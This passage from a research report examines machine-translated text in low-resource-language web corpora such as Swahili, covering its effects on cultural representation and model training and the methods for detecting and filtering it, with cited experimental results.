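Chen's figures could be used for a more direct test. To check the method, Chen also ran LaBSE on professional translations of the same sentences into all 20 languages. These were 0.062 apart on average, compared with 0.215 for the calibration articles. If the flagged Swahili articles are close translations from English, their distance from the English ones should be closer to the English-Swahili distance for professional translations than to that for independently written articles. A small distance would show only that two articles are similar, not whose opinion they express or whether Swahili speakers share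 it.

### Does translation make a text foreign?

One objection is that speakers often choose to translate and read foreign works. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, translated *Julius Caesar* and *The Merchant of Venice* into Swahili. He titled the second *Mabepari wa Venisi*, "The Capitalists of Venice", a pointed choice for a socialist. These translations are part of Swahili literature, and a corpus without them would represent Swahili readers less well.

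But Nyerere chose the plays and decided how they should sound in Swahili, whereas the Ohio advice page could have been translated without any Swahili speaker choosing it. Its owner published it in 40 languages to earn advertising income, and outside volunteers made similar decisions on some Wikipedia editions. Readers have a little influence, since a page without visitors earns nothing from advertising. However, an extra translation costs so little that the owner has no reason to delete an unpopular one, and a crawler will store it even if no Swahili speaker has ever read it.

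Another objection is that native authors can write about outside subjects and hold outside views. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) collected news in ten African languages, using local sources to make the data relevant to speakers. Its Swahili articles came from the Swahili service of Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Faisal and colleagues found that only about 17% of the names in these articles related to the main Swahili-speaking countries and their neighbours. In the Luo articles, which came from the Kenyan station Ramogi FM, more than 80% related to Kenya.

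The publisher is probably one reason for the difference, though Luo speakers also live in a smaller area. Foreign broadcasters supply a good deal of the news in African languages. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists VOA as a source for 11 of these languages, the BBC for ten and Deutsche Welle for three. Some of their stories may be translated from English. But a Tanzanian journalist who writes in Swahili for VOA is still a native author, and a story full of American names may be what listeners in Dodoma want during a US election.

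Countries with larger economies also tend to get more mentions in text that was not translated. In the TyDi-QA questions, which were written separately in each language, the size of a country's economy explained about half of the variation in how often the questions referred to it, while its distance from where the language is spoken explained only about 8%. The questions were based on Wikipedia articles, which already favour rich countries, so speakers choosing freely might have asked about different places.

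These examples weaken the assumption that native-authored text has a local perspective, but they offer less support for mass translation. The VOA journalist can decide, rightly or wrongly, what a Swahili audience needs explained, while the software that translated the Ohio page made no such decision.

A third objection is that no community has one view, so a translation has no single Swahili perspective to displace. Swahili speakers live in Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and they include Muslims and Christians, bankers and farmers. Even a well-documented language label reveals little about whom a dataset represents. Among datasets that record which countries they represent, *AtlasNLP* (2026) found that the United States, the United Kingdom and India accounted for about half of the English records. Chen warns that the Chinese Wikipedia mostly reflects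 editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora, because mainland China blocks the site.

This is a good reason not to score texts by how "authentically Swahili" they are, but texts can still differ in how representative they are. If Swahili speakers disagree about whether a junior employee should speak up before an older boss, a corpus of their writing should contain both views, in roughly the proportions in which people express them. The Ohio page adds to one side without any Swahili speaker having taken that side. It also adds the same opinion in 39 other languages, so one person's advice may look like agreement among 40 communities in a model's training data.

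If a corpus records only the language of each text, Nyerere's Shakespeare, a Kenyan journalist's translation of her own article and the Ohio page would all be labelled "Swahili". Critics of mass translation therefore can't use the label to show how much of a corpus expresses outsiders' views, and corpus builders can't use it to show that the text represents Swahili speakers. Marking every translation would solve only part of the problem, because Nyerere's Shakespeare and the Ohio page would still have the same label. The corpus would also need to record who chose to publish each text in Swahili, and for whom.

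## What do language models learn from it?

A page of text can teach a model how a language works, some facts, and some ideas about what is good or normal. Translation affects each of these differently. A good Swahili translation of an English chemistry lesson may teach a model plenty of chemistry, less about how Swahili speakers phrase things, and nothing about what they consider good or normal.

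Most experiments with translated training text test language skill, and some test factual knowledge. Evidence about models' values comes mainly from studies that examine finished models and try to work out what shaped them.

### Wikipedia and web text in Arabic and Basque

In *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing* (2023), Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues trained a small language model on each of three Arabic Wikipedia editions as they stood in January 2023. Each model had 83 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. People wrote most of the Moroccan edition, while most of the Egyptian one came from templates and Google Translate.

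The test had 160 sentences about 20 Arab states, each with one word hidden, such as "Cairo is the capital of ____." A model got credit if the right word was among its ten best guesses. The team also tried a looser limit of 100 guesses.

| Edition | Articles | Words (millions) | Right within 10 guesses | Right within 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Arabic | 1,197,467 | 259 | 43% | 51% |
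| Egyptian Arabic | 1,616,530 | 66 | 8% | 35% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 6,426 | 0.7 | 0% | 1% |

Bad text could explain the Egyptian model's result, but so could a shortage of text, since the Egyptian edition has only a quarter as many words as the main one. The Moroccan model did worst of all despite learning mostly from human writing, so size clearly matters. The sample sentences are also in standard Arabic, which favours the model trained on the main edition, and they test knowledge of Arab countries as much as command of the language. A model is unlikely to learn facts such as Morocco's currency from an encyclopedia full of articles about galaxies. Cutting the main edition down to 66 million words before training would have shown how much of the gap comes from size.

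The team also removed the 480,000 bot-written articles from the main Arabic edition, which made up 40% of its articles but only 3% of its words. The new model got 73 of the 160 sentences right within ten guesses, compared with 69 before. Alshahrani and colleagues conclude that bot-written articles can harm a model, but a difference of four sentences could easily be luck, and on a separate test of word analogies every score changed by less than two percentage points. It is safer to conclude that the original model learned almost nothing from the bot-written articles.

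A Basque experiment kept the amount of text more equal. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues, 2022) describes EusCrawl, a corpus collected from 33 hand-picked websites, mostly news sites. EusCrawl has 423 million tokens, and the Basque part of CC100, which comes from filtered Common Crawl pages, has 416 million. Native speakers who didn't know which corpus each document came from rated 66% of a sample from EusCrawl as high quality, compared with less than a third for both CC100 and mC4.

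The team then trained a model of about 125 million parameters on each corpus and fine-tuned it on examples of each test task. The average scores over five tasks were 66.5 for EusCrawl, 67.9 for CC100, 67.2 for mC4 and 58.9 for Basque Wikipedia, which has only 66 million tokens. So EusCrawl, the corpus that readers liked best, gave no advantage over CC100 or mC4. Most of the small gap comes from one task, identifying people's stance on vaccines in tweets, where scores varied a lot between runs. Without that task, the three averages are within half a point of each other.

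This result is reassuring about messy web text, but the study didn't test the effect of machine translation. The readers had a category for text that seemed automatically generated or empty but none for translated text, so nobody knows how much machine-translated text each corpus contained. The tasks also had the models sort and label text rather than write it, and Artetxe and colleagues point out that quality may matter more for writing.

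Document quality may also matter mainly at the low end. Oepen and colleagues trained three Spanish models, each with 2.15 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from HPLT 3.0. The model trained on the lowest-rated documents did clearly worse than the one trained on a random sample, but the one trained on the highest-rated documents did not do clearly better. Small languages often lack tests good enough to detect such harm. Oepen and colleagues could not use Basque in their comparisons of corpora, for example, because scores on the Basque tests didn't rise steadily during training.

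### Training on deliberate translations

Several teams have deliberately translated English text and trained models on it, usually with good results. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of English web pages, which a classifier had selected for educational value, into nine languages. They translated one sentence at a time, using the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the translation system NLLB-200. They then trained a new model of the same size on about 1.5 trillion tokens of the resulting data, all of it machine-translated except the original English pages.

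In Swahili, this model averaged 44.4% on tests of reasoning and understanding. Gemma, a Google model with twice as many parameters, scored 40.2%, and AfriTeVa, a model made for African languages, scored 40.6%. In Welsh, this model scored 38.7%, while BritLLM, a larger model that supports Welsh, scored 37.1%.

Because the tests are multiple choice, a model that knows no Swahili still scores well above zero. Pythia, which learned mainly from English, got 36.9% in Swahili and 31.6% in Welsh. Measured from Pythia's score, the new model's Swahili lead over Gemma is larger than it looks. But the scores also exaggerate the new model's leads, because many of the tests are adapted from English ones, which suits a model trained on translated English. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* notes that translated tests tend to be easier than native ones.

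The comparison also doesn't show that translated Swahili is as good as native Swahili. The new model had more than 100 billion tokens of translated Swahili, while all the Swahili in FineWeb2 comes to about 570 million words. A huge amount of translated text worked better than a small amount of web text, which is useful to know if no more web text exists.

*Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data* (Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024) made a fairer comparison by training models on similar amounts of web text and translated English. The Hindi models had 85 million parameters and learned from about 2.4 billion words. The Gujarati models had 28 million parameters because the team had only 900 million words of Gujarati web text. For some versions, the team first used a small model trained on web text to remove the translated documents it predicted least well.

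| Training text | Hindi, understanding | Hindi, writing | Gujarati, understanding | Gujarati, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 77.6 | 32.0 | 80.0 | 15.5 |
| Translated, unfiltered | 74.3 | 31.1 | 77.7 | 14.4 |
| Translated, filtered | 76.6 | 31.1 | 79.6 | 15.3 |
| Translated, filtered, then 10% web text | 77.5 | not tested | 80.2 | not tested |

Training on unfiltered translations lowered the Hindi model's understanding score by three points, and filtering recovered most of the loss. The largest drop was in judging the sentiment of Hindi film reviews, from 72.6 to 64.4. The results in the last row make translation look slightly better than it is, because those models had 10% more training than the others. The "web text" may also include some machine-translated pages, which would make the two kinds of training text more alike and hide part of the difference.

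A little native text at the end of training seems to help a lot. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reports on models of 124 to 774 million parameters. When native text was scarce, those trained first on translations and then on native text often outperformed those trained on native text alone.

Oepen and colleagues made the largest set of translations for others to use. Besides the educational pages, they translated 100 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC, another English web corpus, producing a further 2.3 trillion tokens across the same 36 languages. They mention encouraging results from small first experiments but give no scores, and they call for larger studies that pay more attention to language quality.

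### Grammar, idiom and local knowledge

Models trained on translated text do worse on tests of the language itself. *Dialects of Translationese* compared 125-million-parameter English models, one trained on ordinary English web text and the others on English translations from 24 languages. The main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on native English had a perplexity of 11.8 on news, and the one trained on translations from Swahili had 13.3. None of the other translated sources matched native English either.

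The models also had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. With 100 megabytes of text, the native model got 67.1% right and the one trained on translations from Swedish got 67.7%. With a gigabyte, the native model got 75.4%, the Swedish-derived model 74.4%, and the Swahili-derived model 72.8%. These gaps are modest, but the gap could be larger for a Swahili model trained on text translated from English, because translation systems work best when translating into English.

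Doshi and colleagues found a bigger loss when they trained English models on text translated from Hindi. The score on a test of whether sentences are acceptable English fell from 40.3 to 34.0, even after filtering. Scores on other English tests fell much less. Wang and colleagues' model got 65% on French grammar and vocabulary, while every other multilingual model in the comparison got at least 72%.

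How much factual knowledge a model shows depends on which facts the test covers. School science keeps its content in translation, and Wang and colleagues' model did well on science questions in several languages. It did badly on COPAL-ID, a set of questions that Indonesians wrote about everyday causes and effects in their own culture. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%. The model got 48.8% after training on 1.5 trillion tokens, so it had apparently learned nothing from them that this test could detect.

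Wang and colleagues then trained the model on another 90 billion tokens, half of them from ordinary web pages in the same ten languages. The French score rose to 75% and the Indonesian score to 57.6%, although web text made up less than 3% of the model's total training data. The translated pages were all educational, while the web pages covered a much wider range of subjects, so the improvement may be due as much to that variety as to native authorship.

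The clearest comparison is in *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes four models that differ only in their Norwegian training text. Two learned from Norwegian web pages in HPLT 2.0 and HPLT 3.0, and two learned from English text that different systems had translated into Norwegian. Throughout training, the web-text models were better at Norwegian idioms and at quiz questions about Norwegian culture. The translated-text models eventually did better on Norwegian versions of two American tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science.

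Translation moves general knowledge between languages quite well, but a model can't learn Norwegian idioms from a translated English page whose author never had them in mind. Models for low-resource languages have the most to gain from this general knowledge, but they also have the least native text for learning what translation leaves out.

### Why translated text can help some models and harm others

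The successful projects started from educational English pages, whereas the mass-translated web articles that Thompson and colleagues traced were mostly low-quality advice. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* found that translations of varied English prepared a model for native text better than translations of simplified English did. The short, predictable sentences that appear in the most languages on the web should therefore make relatively poor training material, even when translated perfectly.

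Better translation software also helps. *Dialects of Translationese* reports a correlation of −0.83 between translation quality for each source language and the perplexity of the resulting small models, so better translations went with clearly better models. Doshi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small English models on translated text. Text from Hindi, after filtering and with some extra web text, gave an average score of 70.3, almost the same as original English (70.9), while text from Gujarati gave only 62.3. They suspect the gap comes from weaker translation from Gujarati and the greater mixture of English in Hindi web text.

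Wang and colleagues got nearly the same scores from NLLB-200 as from a larger general-purpose language model, but they compared the two only in French, German and Spanish, which both systems translate well. The choice of system may still matter in languages that they translate poorly. None of these experiments used anything like the Greenlandic Wikipedia articles that readers found unintelligible.

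Finally, these teams knew which text was translated, so they could filter it, decide how much to use and save the web text for the end of training. A developer who downloads a Swahili web corpus gets the same kinds of text without the labels, so a model may finish its training on the worst translations. It is therefore consistent to support using machine translation to make training data while objecting to unlabelled translations in a corpus.

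### Cultural bias in Arabic models

Naous and colleagues tested 16 models that could handle Arabic and found a widespread bias towards Western names, foods and places. One model suggested an alcoholic drink to follow evening prayers. In stories the models generated, words such as "poor" appeared more often for characters with Arab names than for those with Western names, and many of the stories about Arab-named characters opened with a birth into a poor, modest family. Most models were also better at recognising Western place names in Arabic text than Arab ones, in some cases by about 20 points on a 100-point scale.

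Naous and colleagues suggest that Western content in Arabic training text may be a major cause. The preference also appeared in models trained only on Arabic, where English training text can't directly explain it. But the team did not train models on different mixtures of native and translated text, so they can't tell how much of the preference comes from translation.

A follow-up study, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), gives a reason to be careful with this explanation. It uses matching tests in Arabic and English, built with 58,086 names of people, places, foods and other things. One test has sentences in which only an Arab name makes sense. The bias score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a Western name a higher probability than an Arab one. If a model ranks 20 out of 50 Western cities above Tripoli in a sentence about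 an Arab city, its score for Tripoli is 40%. A model that uses the context correctly should score close to 0%.

The models were less biased in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases. For names and places, English bias scores were as low as 15% to 30%. Food and drink were an exception, with clear bias in both languages. In a separate test, Llama 3.3 70B had to pick out the place name in a passage. In Arabic, it found 95.6% of Western places and 80.7% of Arab ones, compared with 99.9% and 98.6% in English.

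If the models simply knew too little about Arab places, they should have struggled in English too. Naous and Xu traced much of the difference to features of written Arabic:

- Many Arab names are also ordinary words. *Makloube* is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped". Western names spelled in Arabic letters rarely have a second meaning.
- Other languages use the same script. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane looks like the Persian word for "weight", and a multilingual model reads both languages.
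- Models split text into tokens before reading it, and common words often become a single token. Models did worst on place names that were a single token, especially if the same token was also an ordinary word.

The models did best on names that appear between about a thousand and a hundred thousand times in mC4. They did worse on names that appear more than a million times, because many of these are also common words. Adding more Arabic text might therefore do little to improve results on such names.

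This shows that a Western preference in a model's output is weak evidence of Western authorship in its training text, though it doesn't explain the drink after prayers or the stories about poverty, which have nothing to do with recognising a word. A preference for lasagna over *makloube* also isn't a moral or political value. Naous and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' answers to social survey questions were closer to Western opinion in several languages, but a survey can't show which training documents produced an answer.

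### Is the cause translated text or English itself?

Suppose a chatbot, writing in Swahili, advises a young clerk in Dodoma to speak up before her older boss. It might have learned this from the translated Ohio advice page, or from millions of English pages and then expressed it in Swahili. In the second case, it would give the same advice even if Swahili speakers had written all of its Swahili training text.

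English is dominant enough to make this plausible. It accounts for 55% of the tokens in HPLT 3.0 and 78% of those in FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined. FineWeb has roughly 32,000 English words for every Swahili word in FineWeb2. Developers also later train models how to answer, and much of that training may be in English too.

Skills seem to transfer from one language to another. In the last stages of their project, Wang and colleagues added multiple-choice questions based on English web pages, English question-and-answer data and computer code. The model's score on a broad knowledge test in Swahili rose from 26.5% to 31.1%, although none of the added data was in Swahili. Guessing would score 25%, so the model may mostly have learned how to take the test. If a model can learn test-taking from English data and use it in Swahili, it could probably also pick up an opinion from English data and express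 it in Swahili.

An experiment could separate the two causes by training four models matched in size, training method and amount of Swahili text. The percentages below are invented. They show how often each model's answers tell the clerk to speak first.

| Swahili training text | Without English text | With a large amount of English text |
|---|---|---|
| Native-authored | 40% | 65% |
| Translated from English | 70% | 75% |

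With these results, translated text would add 30 percentage points in a model that had never been trained on English, but only 10 in a model that had. English would add 25 points even when all the Swahili text was native. Someone who compared only the two models without English would greatly overestimate how much cleaning the Swahili corpus would change a real chatbot. The researchers would also need to ask Swahili speakers the same questions, because the 40% that came from native text might not match their answers.

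Researchers could train a fifth model on articles that Swahili speakers wrote themselves about the subjects of the translated pages. This would show whether any difference came from the opinions in the translations or just from their subjects.

*MultiSynt/MT* comes close to this design, since its four models differ only in their Norwegian text. But it measured idioms, cultural knowledge and standard skills, not values, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Doshi and colleagues asked their models about values. The Norwegian result makes it plausible that the origin of the text would also affect opinions, because cultural knowledge and opinions often come from the same pages, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

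The experiment would be harder to run in Swahili than in Norwegian. Someone would first have to assemble a large collection of Swahili text with known authors. If it contained only a few hundred million words, the models trained without English might be too weak to give sensible advice.

### Can bad translations make the next translations worse?

Many people worry about a feedback loop, which MIT Technology Review called a doom spiral when describing Wikipedia in small languages. A translation system produces a bad Greenlandic sentence, someone publishes it, and a crawler stores it. A developer then trains a new system on the crawl, the new system learns the mistake, and its translations go online too. Each step is plausible, but some have much better evidence than others.

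| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Software produces poor translations | Measured in large languages; fluent readers report it in small ones |
| People publish them uncorrected | Documented on Wikipedia and commercial sites |
| Web corpora keep them | Inferred from the filtering steps; the share in small languages is unmeasured |
| Models trained on them lose language skill | Measured for fairly good translations, inferred for very bad ones |
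| The resulting systems translate worse | Measured in one small experiment, with mixed results |
| Their output returns to the web and repeats the process | Inferred |

In a small experiment, Doshi and colleagues trained models on original English and either Hindi web text or Hindi that software had translated from English, then tested them as translators. The scores measure how closely the output matches a human translation, and 100 is a perfect match. From English into Hindi, the model trained on web text scored 46.6, while two models trained on translated Hindi scored 44.1 and 45.7. For Gujarati, the model trained on web text scored 26.4, and the two trained on translated text scored 26.8 and 26.7.

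Training on translated text slightly harmed translation into Hindi and made almost no difference for Gujarati. The translated text came from a good system, and a filter had removed the worst of it, so the experiment tested the loop under favourable conditions. It also covered only one round, since nobody published the new models' translations and trained another generation on them.

Even if translation systems learn from their predecessors' output, quality need not keep falling. Suppose a system makes 10 serious errors per 100 sentences when it learns from clean text, and each new system also picks up half of the errors in its predecessor's output. The second system makes 15, the third 17.5 and the fourth 18.75, and the total never goes above 20. Errors would grow without limit only if each system picked up at least as many as its predecessor made. Better software and human correction reduce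 the number of errors passed on, while a larger share of translated text in the corpus increases it. Small languages have the weakest software, the least human correction and the largest share of translated text.

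## Can machine-translated text be found and filtered out?

Only some machine-translated text can be found and filtered out. Some translated pages have identifying marks in their code, but without these, a translation can be hard to distinguish from other text, especially in a language with few examples for training a detector.

*MT Detection in Web-Scraped Parallel Corpora* (Rarrick, Quirk and Lewis, 2011) describes an algorithm for removing machine translation from parallel text, because it can introduce errors into the translation systems trained on it. Rarrick, Quirk and Lewis had both language versions of every text, but someone building a Swahili corpus usually has only the Swahili page.

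### Traces in the page's code

Translation plug-ins often add their own tags to a page's HTML, and a corpus builder can search for these before extracting the text. Bitextor's *warc2text*, a program that processes saved web pages, accepts rules that specify an HTML tag, one of its attributes and a pattern to match. One rule, for example, discards every page with a "meta" tag named "translation-stats". ParaCrawl, the project behind Bitextor, has a list of rules for common plug-ins. The project's makers have privately estimated that such rules remove most scraped bitext in many low-resource languages, which is the best sign that the method works.

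Burchell and colleagues searched for similar tags when they built HPLT 2.0. The method takes little computation, works in any language and can catch a flawless translation, because it doesn't depend on the wording. A match is also evidence of machine translation specifically, which most other methods can't provide.

The absence of a match is much weaker evidence than a match. Translation services have no common standard for marking their output, so the rules need regular retesting as the services change, according to Ctrl.blog's *How to detect machine-translated webpages*. Site owners also control some of the marks. For example, the European Commission's translation plug-in for WordPress has a setting for the visibility of the machine translation notice. Text pasted from Google Translate into an ordinary page has no plug-in tags to find. Burchell and colleagues describe their removal of machine-generated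 text as limited.

A careless rule can also remove original pages. If a Tanzanian newspaper installs a plug-in to offer its Swahili articles in English, the plug-in's code may appear on the Swahili originals too, so the rule has to match something that only the translated versions contain.

The builder must apply these rules while the HTML is still available. FineWeb2's text has already lost its tags, so checking it this way requires going back to the original crawl, which would be worth doing for at least a few languages. Bitextor's program can also keep only the pages that match, so a researcher could use it to count the tagged translations in a Swahili crawl. With well-chosen rules, that count would give a minimum for the machine-translated share, which no survey has provided.

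Robots.txt files and crawl dates can also help identify machine translations, whatever their wording. HPLT 2.0's cleaned version leaves out pages that site owners closed to crawlers with robots.txt, which probably include some machine translations whose owners followed Google's old advice to block them. Crawl dates help with languages that gained translation software recently, such as Fon, because pages crawled before then are unlikely to be machine-translated.

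### Sentences that appear in many languages

Corpus builders could also filter by multi-way parallelism, for example by removing a Swahili page if most of its sentences have counterparts in eight or more languages. This would remove the Ohio advice page however well its translation read. Better translation might make such pages easier to catch, since LASER, the program that matched the sentences in ccMatrix, favours translations that stay close to the original.

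A filter that removes text found in many languages would also remove Bible verses, EU law and other texts that people translated. That would leave almost nothing in Chokwe or Kamba. The filter would also miss a page that someone translated from English into Swahili alone, because that page has only one counterpart.

Thompson and colleagues report that their code can build the groups of matching sentences in about a day on a single rented server, but they started from pairs that Schwenk's team had already found. For a new crawl, the builder would first have to compare billions of sentences to find such pairs, and the version of LASER used for ccMatrix covers only about 90 languages. Thompson and colleagues also didn't test group size against pages of known origin, so it is unknown how many native pages a given cut-off would remove.

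### The habits of translated text

If a page has no tags and no known counterparts, a filter can judge it only by its wording. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate native-authored text from human translations. The classifiers used sentence length, variety of vocabulary, punctuation and the frequency of function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "also"). In German, frequent use of *auch* ("also") was the strongest sign of original writing, while *äußerst* ("extremely") pointed towards translation.

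The classifiers were right more than 99% of the time on passages of about 2,000 tokens from European Parliament speeches in German, Spanish, Greek and English. On a stricter collection, limited to confirmed native speakers, accuracy was 97% for German, 94% for English and 89% for Spanish. The stricter German and Spanish sets were smaller, but the English ones were the same size, so a lack of training text can't explain the whole drop.

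Pashto, which has about 50 million speakers but little digital text, is closer to the low-resource languages this report covers. Its classifier correctly labeled 87.5% of 200 ten-sentence samples. The native samples came from the Pashto Wikipedia, and Valentini and colleagues warn that some of them may be translations. The native samples were also all article openings, while the translated ones came from any part of an article, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize openings.

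Although the classifiers were trained only on human translations, they also detected many machine translations. In Pashto, they flagged 83% of translations by Google's Gemini and 78% of those by Meta's Llama. This is encouraging if the native samples really were native. In German, the classifier flagged every Gemini and Llama translation on the original data, but only 76% of Gemini's and 61% of Llama's on the stricter data.

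The German classifier also flagged 60% of the passages that Gemini wrote directly in German and 38% of Llama's. Valentini and colleagues can't tell whether these models partly work in English or imitate translated text from their training data. Either way, such a filter would treat some AI writing as translation. That might not matter to a corpus builder who wants only human writing, but anyone using the filter to measure machine translation would get too high a figure. A native German speaker who judged a small sample of sentences flagged none of those that Gemini had written in German, so readers may not notice the signs that the classifier detects.

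Subject matter is another source of error. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* describes classifiers that rely on topics or place names instead of signs of translation, and tests for this by hiding the place names. A Swahili classifier with this fault might remove a Tanzanian's account of a visit to Ohio and keep a translated hotel page about Mombasa.

Translationese is also a matter of degree. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, point out that a translation can read naturally and an original can read awkwardly. They trained one small language model on literal translations and another on idiomatic ones, then scored each new translation with both:

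score = log P(literal model) − log P(idiomatic model)

Each P is the probability the model assigns to the translation, given the source text. With base-10 logarithms, the score is 2 if the literal model assigns a probability 100 times higher than the idiomatic model does. A higher score means more translationese.

The models were trained on 1,000 passages of *Oliver Twist*, machine-translated into Chinese in both styles. The score separated literal from idiomatic translations with 96% accuracy on other passages from the novel, and 79% to 82% on translations into German and French. An ordinary classifier trained on the same Chinese examples fell from 95% to between 57% and 61%. The comparison favours the score somewhat, because the team picked the best cut-off for each test set. The score also requires the source text, which a corpus builder doesn't have. But the classifier's drop in accuracy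 is a good reason not to train a detector on a large language and use it on a small one, as a corpus builder might do when the small language has few examples.

### Machine or human translator?

*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) reports the most relevant test for Swahili. It compared human and machine translations of the same source sentences, so a detector couldn't use the subject matter to tell them apart. The detector saw only the translation. The Swahili and Afrikaans texts came from FLORES+, a standard collection for testing translation systems, and SMOL, which is more conversational.

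The team asked three language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, whether a person or a machine had translated each text. They also trained two smaller models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, as classifiers, using 3,000 examples per language for Swahili and Afrikaans. The classifiers' input was either a single sentence or a passage of up to 300 tokens, typically two to five sentences.

In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's recall on machine translations and on human translations. Guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover the three prompted models or the two classifiers.

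| Test text | MT caught by prompted models | Human translations they wrongly flagged | Classifiers' balanced accuracy, sentences | Classifiers' balanced accuracy, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 14–27% | 23–27% | 64–66% | 73–75% |
| Swahili, SMOL | 37–46% | 17–23% | 55–59% | 62–84% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 23–31% | 18–22% | 64–67% | 87–97% |
| Afrikaans, SMOL | 24–33% | 19–21% | 67–75% | 80–94% |
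| English, EU law | 16–23% | 26–32% | 66–71% | 66–80% |
| Spanish, EU law | 57–60% | 12–16% | 64–65% | 69–77% |

On Swahili FLORES+ text, the prompted models did no better than chance. GPT-5 did worse, flagging 14% of the machine translations and 25% of the human ones, so deleting everything it flagged would have increased the machine-translated share. Adding six labelled examples to the prompt made little difference. Yemanberhan and colleagues say that these models reliably recognise human translations, but that seems too generous, because a program that labelled three-quarters of all texts "human" at random would recognise just as many. All three models date from 2025. Newer ones may detect machine translation better, though they probably also translate better.

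The trained classifiers did better, especially on longer passages, but their results are hard to predict. On conversational Swahili passages, XLM-R scored 84% and mDeBERTa only 62%. On conversational Afrikaans, mDeBERTa scored 94% and XLM-R 80%. Without a labelled sample of the corpus, a builder could not tell which one to use.

The classifiers missed more machine translations when the text came from systems they were not trained on. The team trained them on the output of four openly available systems, then also tested them in English and Spanish on translations by the three commercial models. Recall on machine translations fell in all 20 comparisons, by 6 to 12 percentage points. On passages of EU law in English, for example, mDeBERTa detected 94% of the translations from the open systems and 85% of those from the commercial ones.

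The team didn't run this test in Swahili or Afrikaans, where all the machine translations came from the four familiar systems. Much of the translated Swahili on the web probably came from Google Translate, often older versions of it. The 73–75% may therefore be too high for a real corpus.

Better translations were harder for the prompted models to detect. Across all the languages, with six examples in the prompt, these models flagged about 45% of the lowest-quality machine translations but only 15% to 17% of the highest-quality ones. On longer passages, mDeBERTa's rate also fell as translation quality rose, from 88% to 55%. XLM-R's rate, however, stayed between 80% and 83% at every level of quality.

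For corpus builders, the study's biggest limitation is that it contains no native-authored text. It separates machine translations from the human translations in FLORES+, which were also made from English. The classifier might easily label a Swahili novelist's prose as human because it lacks the patterns of machine translation, or it might misclassify the prose because it wasn't trained on native writing. Yemanberhan and colleagues' results don't show which is more likely. They also acknowledge that some of the "human" translations may have started as machine-translated drafts.

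### What a 75% detector would remove

Suppose a detector correctly labels 75% of machine-translated documents and 75% of native documents, which is a generous assumption. The table shows the results for a corpus of a million documents, all either machine-translated or native.

| MT share before | Translated documents removed | Native documents removed | Documents left | MT share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
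| 10% | 75,000 | 225,000 | 700,000 | 3.6% |
| 40% | 300,000 | 150,000 | 550,000 | 18% |
| 70% | 525,000 | 75,000 | 400,000 | 44% |

If 40% of the documents are machine-translated, two-thirds of the documents the detector removes are machine-translated, but so are 18% of those it keeps. If only 10% are machine-translated, three of every four documents it removes are native. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, and it removes more native text in the second only because there is more native text to mislabel.

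Penedo and colleagues describe the same problem in language identification. Software that does well on a balanced test can do badly on the web, where documents in a large language greatly outnumber those in a small one. In some small-language corpora, more than 90% of the documents were in a related larger language.

A detector like this is more useful for estimating how much of a corpus is machine-translated than for finding the individual translated documents. It flags 75% of translated documents and 25% of native ones, so if it flags 45% of a corpus, the machine-translated share is 40%. The estimate is sensitive to the detector's error rates, so its error rate on native text has to be measured first. If it mislabels 30% of native documents instead of 25%, the same 45% means a share of only 33%.

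Judging whole websites should also work better than judging single pages, because all the pages on a mass-translated site are usually translations. If a detector with 75% accuracy labelled 25 pages from one site and made its errors independently, the majority label would be right more than 99% of the time. Real errors wouldn't be independent, since every page of a personal blog shares one author's style. But a Swahili speaker could catch many of these mistakes by reading a few pages from each of the largest sites.

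### Why better translation doesn't make the content local

If the owner of the Ohio site switches to much better translation software, the Swahili becomes idiomatic, and a detector that relies on awkward wording stops flagging it. Jessica still works at a bank in Columbus, and the page still includes the advice to ask for a yearly review, since better software doesn't change who decided to give that advice.

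According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, translation tends to flatten or omit idioms. Good software may restore some of them, but it can't supply a Tanzanian employee's experience of asking for a promotion if there wasn't one in the English page.

A developer could ask a language model to use local names and places when translating, which would remove clues that both readers and classifiers use. The page would look local, but it would still recommend speaking up in front of an older boss, even though no Swahili speaker had given that advice.

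The opposite error is also possible. If a Kenyan journalist translates her own English article into Swahili with poor software, a detector may well flag the result, even though its content is Kenyan. A filter based on wording therefore removes clumsy translations first, regardless of who wrote the originals. The filtered corpus may read much better but contain almost the same share of outside content. Plug-in tags and multi-way parallelism should remain more reliable as translation improves, because neither depends on clumsy wording.

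### Delete, label, weight or commission?

Deletion is the simplest option but does the most damage to a small language's corpus. FineWeb2 has 1.2 million Swahili documents. If 40% of them were machine translations, a detector that classified 75% of each kind correctly would remove 360,000 translations and 180,000 native documents, which would be hard to replace. Deletion would also remove translated text from which a model could learn useful general knowledge. It makes most sense for pages with clear tags from translation plug-ins and for text that speakers have found unintelligible, like much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

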